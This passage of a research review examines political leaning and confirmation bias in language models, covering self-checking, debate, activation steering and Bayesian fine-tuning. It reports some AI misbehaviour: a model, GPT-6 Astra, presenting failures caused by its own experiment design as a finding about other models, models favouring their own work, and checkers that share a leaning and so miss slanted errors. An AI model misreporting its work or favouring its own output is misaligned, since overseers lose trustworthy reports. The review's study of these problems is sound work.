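Other researchers have found evidence for parts of the loop. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* showed that people who repeatedly used biased AI systems became more biased themselves. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analyzed millions of comments posted on Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberal users' comments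 became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative, while the tone became more civil. Comments that seemed to involve AI were also more likely to echo the post they replied to.

This looks more like the effect of sycophancy than of a shared leaning. If later models were trained on these comments, their training data would contain two camps further apart, not one uniform opinion. But Wang and colleagues had to infer which comments involved AI from features such as length and how predictable the wording was. They also measured political slant by comparing the comments' wording with speeches in Congress, so a chatbot that made a comment sound more like a politician's speech could make the writer appear more extreme without changing their opinion.

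The last step, in which users' writing changes the next model's leaning, is the least certain. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after the tuning that made them into chatbots. Most of the models' political positions were near the center before tuning, but afterward all three models had positions close to those of strong Democrats. So the leaning that users encounter may depend more on developers' choices during tuning than on how many people express an opinion online. A loop could still form if developers tune models on users' ratings, since people who have adopted a model's view may give higher ratings to answers that repeat it.

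### Advice on ambiguous evidence

None of these experiments shows what happens when a person and a model with a leaning discuss ambiguous evidence. Fisher and colleagues asked participants for opinions and budgets, and Aldahoul and colleagues asked whether participants supported or opposed a proposal. One of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks involved updating a belief on evidence, but they stated exactly how strong the evidence was so that they could score the answers. The history summaries came closest, because their facts were accurate and their emphasis differed. But readers saw only one version of each event, and the researchers asked them about related political issues, not how they interpreted the events.

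In the earlier example, employment fell after a minimum-wage increase, in a month when a large factory also closed. If one adviser gives this a likelihood ratio of 3, a reader who starts at 50% should move to 75%. If another blames the factory and gives it a ratio of 1, the reader should stay at 50%. Since the reader can't show that either adviser is wrong, people might be easier to influence when evidence is ambiguous than on questions with a clear answer. But someone with a strong opinion can also find a reason to prefer their own reading.

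Researchers also don't know whether people are less swayed by an adviser's leaning if they first form their own view of a study. An experiment could have some people rate the study before hearing from the adviser and others only afterward, and ask both groups about minimum wages in general. That would show whether the adviser changed how people read the evidence or only what they concluded from it.

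## Can language models catch and correct this bias in themselves and each other?

Language models can catch some of their own and each other's mistakes, but a checker is likely to miss mistakes caused by a leaning it shares. Telling models to be careful has had uneven results, and letting copies of a model debate has often made its answers worse. Training a model on a Bayesian program's answers or adjusting its internal activity looks more promising, but researchers have mostly tried these methods on other biases or on simple tasks.

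### What a shared leaning does to a checker

Suppose a model writes a long review of minimum-wage research that contains 20 errors. A checker that catches 70% of all errors would leave 6. But suppose 12 of the errors come from the model's leaning toward the view that minimum wages cause job losses, such as excusing a weak study because it found them, and the checker is a copy of the same model. If it catches 70% of the other 8 errors but only 10% of these 12, about 13 remain.

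About 11 of those 13 exaggerate job losses. When someone combines many judgments, unrelated errors partly cancel out, but errors in the same direction add up. More copies don't help much either. Another independent check would cut the 6 remaining errors to about 2 in the first case, but only cut 13 to about 10 in the second. The developer might not notice this, because a test with planted arithmetic mistakes would still show the checker catching 70%.

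Approval from such a checker is weak evidence that a conclusion is sound. Suppose the checker approves 95% of sound conclusions and 90% of wrong conclusions caused by the leaning. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so approval should raise a reader's confidence in a conclusion from 80% to only 81%. If the checker approved just 30% of the wrong conclusions, the ratio would be about 3.2, and approval should raise confidence from 80% to 93%.

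Rereading one's own argument also adds no new evidence about minimum wages, but it can expose mistakes in reasoning, such as a percentage calculated from the wrong total or an objection raised against one study but not against another with the same flaw.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Companies often have a model judge many items in a single conversation because it costs less than starting a new one for each item. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts affect later ones. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready to use, comments were appropriate and meals were healthy. They judged each of 63 items in a fresh conversation and again after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, in which the answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

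In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common verdict differed from the one it gave in a fresh conversation. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since Temkit asked each question only ten times per condition. The average shift was about 4 percentage points on items where the model had always given the same answer in fresh conversations, and about 14 points where it had been least certain. Five earlier exchanges had about as much effect as fifty.

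Temkit's published numbers don't seem to support its conclusion that models are pulled toward the verdicts they have been giving, especially when these are negative. Temkit defines a positive score as a shift toward the prevailing verdict, but the average score after mostly "no" answers was −0.11. By that definition, "yes" became 11 points more common. "Yes" also became more common after mostly "yes" answers, by 5 points, and after an even mix, by 10.

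Token probabilities support the same conclusion. On the code questions, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of 13% in a fresh conversation, and this rose after both mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories. On Temkit's reading, an even mix moved this model 30 points toward "no", but its probability of "yes" could fall by only about 13 points. So the experiment shows that a history of verdicts changes later ones, mostly where the model is unsure, but it doesn't show that models follow their own precedents.

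Earlier verdicts in the conversation seem to matter more than its length. When Temkit replaced the evenly split verdicts with factual questions, such as the capital of France, GPT-4.1 Nano's shift on the code items shrank from 30 points to 5, and a small Llama model's shrank from 45 to 18.

Judging each item in a fresh conversation removes this influence because there is no history. Where that costs too much, Temkit recommends mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no", but the evidence for this is weak. In a test on three small models, the mixed order produced a significant overall shift from the fresh verdicts, while a sorted order didn't. In the sorted order, "no" became steadily more common as the batch went on. Temkit counts this against sorting, but a perfect judge would have produced the same pattern because the good items came first and the bad ones last.

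A fresh conversation also can't remove a leaning that comes from training.

### Models judging their own work

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models reviewing their own answers without outside feedback usually failed to improve them and sometimes made them worse. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that LLM judges favored text they had written.

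Models have become much better at reasoning since then, and extended thinking helped one Qwen model in DERELAB. But the reasoning models in *First Try Matters* still rarely corrected their answers. Models also still favor their own work. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability didn't reduce this preference and could make it worse.

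A model isn't always wrong to prefer its own answer. Suppose one model is right on 90% of questions and another on 60%, and their errors are unrelated. When exactly one of them is right, it is the stronger model 86% of the time, so that model should usually choose its own answer. To show a bias, researchers have to look at cases where the other answer is better, and they need an independent way to identify those cases.

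Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. The two models in the title are among the strongest available to the public, so the problem isn't confined to older systems.

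A model may prefer its own work because it recognizes its own style, or because it judges work by the same standards it used to produce it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests in which Claude Fable 5.1 designed a graphic with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a simple chart. If the model judges charts by how much they show, it will prefer the cluttered one even when it doesn't know who made either. Hiding the author would remove a preference based on style, but not one based on a shared standard.

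Hong and colleagues also describe a case in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The failures were ambiguous, because either weak models or a badly designed experiment could have caused them, and GPT-6 Astra chose the explanation that didn't involve its own mistake. One case can't show that a leaning was responsible. But checking whether the runs had hit the limit would have shown why they failed, regardless of what the checker thought of the models.

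### Considering the opposite

In 1984, Lord and Lepper, two of the researchers behind the 1979 death-penalty experiment, repeated it with Preston. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which didn't help. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite. This largely removed the biased assimilation. People who already think they are being fair don't know what to change when told to be fair, but "consider the opposite" gives them something specific to do.

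Researchers can test a language model for this bias by showing one fresh copy a study that finds job losses and another copy the same study with the result reversed, then asking both to rate the method. If the first copy gives it 7 out of 10 and the second gives it 4, the result has affected their ratings. A third copy could rate the method without seeing any result, which would help show which of the other two was off. A gap in ratings of how likely the study is to be right would not necessarily show bias, because a surprising result can be a good reason for doubt.

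Telling models to avoid bias has had mixed results. A critical-thinking prompt tested by He and colleagues barely reduced entrenchment on contested opinions. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared debiasing prompts with prompts designed to trigger a bias. It tested GPT-4o mini and two large open models, all now out of date.

| Kind of bias | Example | Effect of the debiasing prompt |
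|---|---|---|
| Response | Choosing the first option listed | 40.5 points less dependence on order |
| Social | Filling gaps with stereotypes | Accuracy up 5.9 points |
| Information processing | Preferring whichever product comes first | Accuracy down 1.1 points |
| Judgment | Raising an estimate after seeing an irrelevant high number | Accuracy down 4.4 points |

Huang and colleagues didn't test confirmation bias, so their results are only a rough guide to how models would handle a leaning. They show that a prompt that helps with one bias can make another worse. Confirmation bias may be closer to the judgment errors, since to correct it a model has to change how it weighs the evidence and can't just ignore something superficial like the order of a list.

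### Debate between copies

Debate is meant to bring out objections that a model wouldn't raise by itself. In one version, two copies of the model argue opposite sides and a judge decides. In another, several copies answer the question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote.

A shared leaning can survive both voting and judged debate. Most of the copies may vote for the answer they all leaned toward, and a judge with the same leaning may rate the arguments for that answer higher. In tests by He and colleagues, debate removed the average drift on forecasts but not on contested opinions or paper review.

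*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* tested the voting version on three small models, with four copies of each and two rounds. Some of the factual questions had slanted wording. One asked what evidence supports the view that small amounts of MSG, a flavor enhancer, are harmful, while another asked what evidence challenges it. The bias therefore came from the question, not from the model's own leaning. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Each cell lists the result for positively slanted wording first, then for negatively slanted wording.

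| Model | By itself | Debate | MoLaCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 40%, 21% | 28%, 17% | 39%, 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 57%, 52% | 43%, 37% | 81%, 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52%, 43% | 26%, 28% | 55%, 52% |

Debate made all these results worse. It also lowered accuracy on a broad test of knowledge by 9 to 14 points, even when the wording was neutral. But on a set of neutrally worded yes-or-no questions, it raised accuracy by 11 points for Phi and Mistral. The exact size of the loss on TruthfulQA is uncertain because nearly all the debate scores are multiples of 1/99, which suggests that they come from about 99 of the more than 800 questions in the full set.

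### Mixing versions of one model

MoLaCE, the method in the last column, is meant to give a single model the benefits of a debate. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers collected pairs of questions that differed only in their slant, measured the difference in activations within each pair, and averaged these differences to get a direction, v, along which the activations shift when the wording is slanted. Adding αv to the activations, with α ranging from −3 to 3, produces seven versions of the model that react differently to the same question.

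MoLaCE then averages the versions' probabilities for each token:

P(token | question) = Σ w(α) × P(token | question, α)

The weights, w(α), depend on how closely the question's activations align with v. They matter because, in one analysis, no fixed value of α gave the right answer on more than 38% of questions, although at least one of the seven values did on roughly 70%. Weighting all seven versions equally gave at most 39% accuracy across the models and wordings, while MoLaCE reached between 39% and 85%.

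MoLaCE made the models less sensitive to wording. The difference between positive and negative slants shrank from 19 points to 4 for Phi, from 5 to 2 for Mistral and from 9 to 3 for Llama. Accuracy also rose when the wording was neutral, by 18 points for Phi, so some of the improvement didn't come from correcting a slant. On the knowledge test, however, the share of questions that Llama got right under all three wordings fell from 59% to 50%.

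The larger problem here is how the researchers found the direction. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the two have in common. If a model leans toward the view that minimum wages cause job losses, no matter how someone asks, both activations contain that leaning and the subtraction mostly removes it from v. All seven versions may therefore keep it. To target such a leaning, researchers would need a different kind of pair, such as two copies of the model that have learned opposite things about minimum wages.

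### Steering away from a bias

Huang and colleagues used a simpler form of steering in *CogBias*. They took the average difference in activations between prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that warned against it, then subtracted a multiple of that difference as the model answered. Across the four kinds of bias, this reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 30% on average.

Steering reduced Qwen2.5-72B's other abilities more than Llama-3.3-70B's. Llama lost less than one point on average across 25 tests of those abilities. Qwen needed much stronger steering for two of the four kinds of bias, and it lost 19 points when the researchers steered it away from judgment biases.

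It is also unclear what the steering removed. Random directions reduced bias almost as much as the learned ones, which were only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one kind of bias worked about as well on the others. If the learned directions had isolated particular biases, these alternatives should have done much worse. Pushing the activations in almost any direction may disrupt the model's usual behavior, including some of its biases.

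The same activations might at least help researchers detect a bias before the model answers. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier that could tell biased prompts from control prompts more than 99% of the time. They realized it was mostly detecting the debiasing instruction, which appeared only in the controls. When they rewrote the prompts so that both versions contained guidance, accuracy was still 97.8%. But one version told the model to trust a mental shortcut and the other told it not to, so the classifier may have been recognizing the advice rather than the bias. A classifier trained on one model also did no better than chance on another.

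### Training on a Bayesian program's answers

Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to update their beliefs. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant isn't told how much the user cares about each of these, but after every round it is shown which flight the user preferred.

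Developers usually train a model on the right answers, which for an assistant that recommends flights are the user's actual choices. But early on, the right answer may depend on things the assistant can't know yet. If the user first picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the shortest, the assistant can't tell whether price or duration mattered. Training it on the user's next choice then rewards a lucky guess. Qiu and colleagues instead trained models on the recommendations of a program that follows Bayes' rule. These recommendations are always the best guess from the evidence so far, though they are sometimes wrong.

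Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, later examined what the models had learned, focusing on a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma. The copy trained on the program's answers made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the right answers. Without either kind of training, the model matched the program close to one-third of the time, the rate expected by chance. The comparison favors the first copy because its training rewarded matching the program.

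The evidence from the models' activations is more convincing. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained classifiers to read each copy's beliefs about the user from its activations. The copy trained on the program's answers had beliefs closer to the program's and used them more fully. The copy trained on right answers held information about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect. When the researchers moved beliefs from the first copy into the second, the second's answers matched the program's more often, though still less often than the first's did.

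Changing the order of the evidence did not significantly affect either trained copy's accuracy. This is encouraging, because order does affect Fryer and colleagues' double counters.

The method is harder to apply to contested questions. In the flight task, a program can calculate exactly how much each choice reveals. Nobody has such a program for minimum-wage studies, so someone would have to estimate their likelihood ratios. If those estimates came from people or models with a leaning, training would pass that leaning on. A model is also unlikely to have strong views about flights, so it could learn to update properly about a stranger's travel preferences and still discount studies it disagrees with.

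### A different model as the checker

A checker from another developer may have different leanings. Suppose it shares the leaning behind only 4 of the review's 12 slanted errors. It would catch 10% of those 4 and 70% of the other 16 errors in the review, leaving about 8 instead of the 13 that a copy would leave. Even a weaker checker can outperform a copy if it makes different mistakes. One that caught half of all errors, whatever their cause, would leave 10.

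*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* suggests that debates between different models should reduce the echo-chamber effect, but does not test this. Models from different developers may still lean the same way. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after tuning, and all three ended up with similar political positions. Developers train on much of the same text, and some train their models on answers written by other models.

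Comparing two models' mistakes on the same questions shows how independent the models are. Suppose each gets 20% of the questions wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4%. If both are wrong on 15%, the second model is wrong on three-quarters of the questions the first gets wrong, so its approval adds little evidence that the first model's answer is right. The questions should cover the subject the second model will check, because two models that make different mistakes in arithmetic may make the same ones in economics.

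Researchers could also prompt the checker to lean the opposite way. It would probably find more of the errors that favor job losses, but it would also raise bad objections to sound points. Someone without either leaning would still have to decide which objections were good.

An outside standard avoids some of these problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 devise training to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in other models, including sycophancy. Public benchmarks decided whether a method had worked, so an agent couldn't pass its own work by judging it favorably. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the behavior, also worked on larger models, and did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

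The same approach could work for biased reading if there were a good benchmark for it. DERELAB is flawed because its expected answer is often "no" where a careful reader would answer "unknown". Agents that trained models to do well on it might make them too quick to reject conclusions.

### Fairer or only less decided

A remedy can also appear to work because the model no longer favors either side. Suppose four models start out 80% confident that minimum wages reduce employment, and each reads two new studies. The correct likelihood ratio is 3 for a study that supports the claim and 1/3 for one that opposes it. The biased model uses 3 for supporting studies but 2/3 for opposing ones. The fair model uses the correct ratios. The underreacting model uses 1.2 and 1/1.2, and the last model answers 50% whatever the studies show.

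| Model | One study on each side | Two studies that find losses | Two studies that find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 89% | 97% | 64% |
| Fair | 80% | 97% | 31% |
| Timid | 80% | 85% | 74% |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If researchers tested only mixed evidence, the timid model would look as good as the fair one. But after two studies that find no losses, the timid model's answer is even further from the correct 31% than the biased model's. This is another reason to include one-sided pairs of studies, as Guess and Coppock did.

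Several of the results above have this problem. Debate reduced the effect of slanted wording on Llama from 9 points to 2, but the share of questions Llama answered correctly also fell, from about half to about a quarter. Llama became less sensitive to the wording because it did badly with both versions, which would look like progress to anyone who measured only the difference between them.

In *CogBias*, the correct answer to an ambiguous question about people from different social groups is "Cannot be determined". A model that always gave that answer would get a perfect score on the ambiguous questions without being any fairer. Slightly more than half of the social-group questions are unambiguous, so researchers can check whether a model still answers those after an attempt to correct its bias.

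Testing calibration on questions with known answers is another useful check. But a model that always answers 50% can be perfectly calibrated on a balanced set of questions, so researchers also need to check that it gives higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also checked whether each model was unsure when it should be, by comparing how evenly it spread its probability over the three flights with the Bayesian program's uncertainty. The correlation was 0.61 for the copy trained on the program's answers and 0.30 for the copy trained on the correct answers. If training had only made a model less confident overall, it would be as unsure about easy choices as hard ones, and the correlation would be close to zero.
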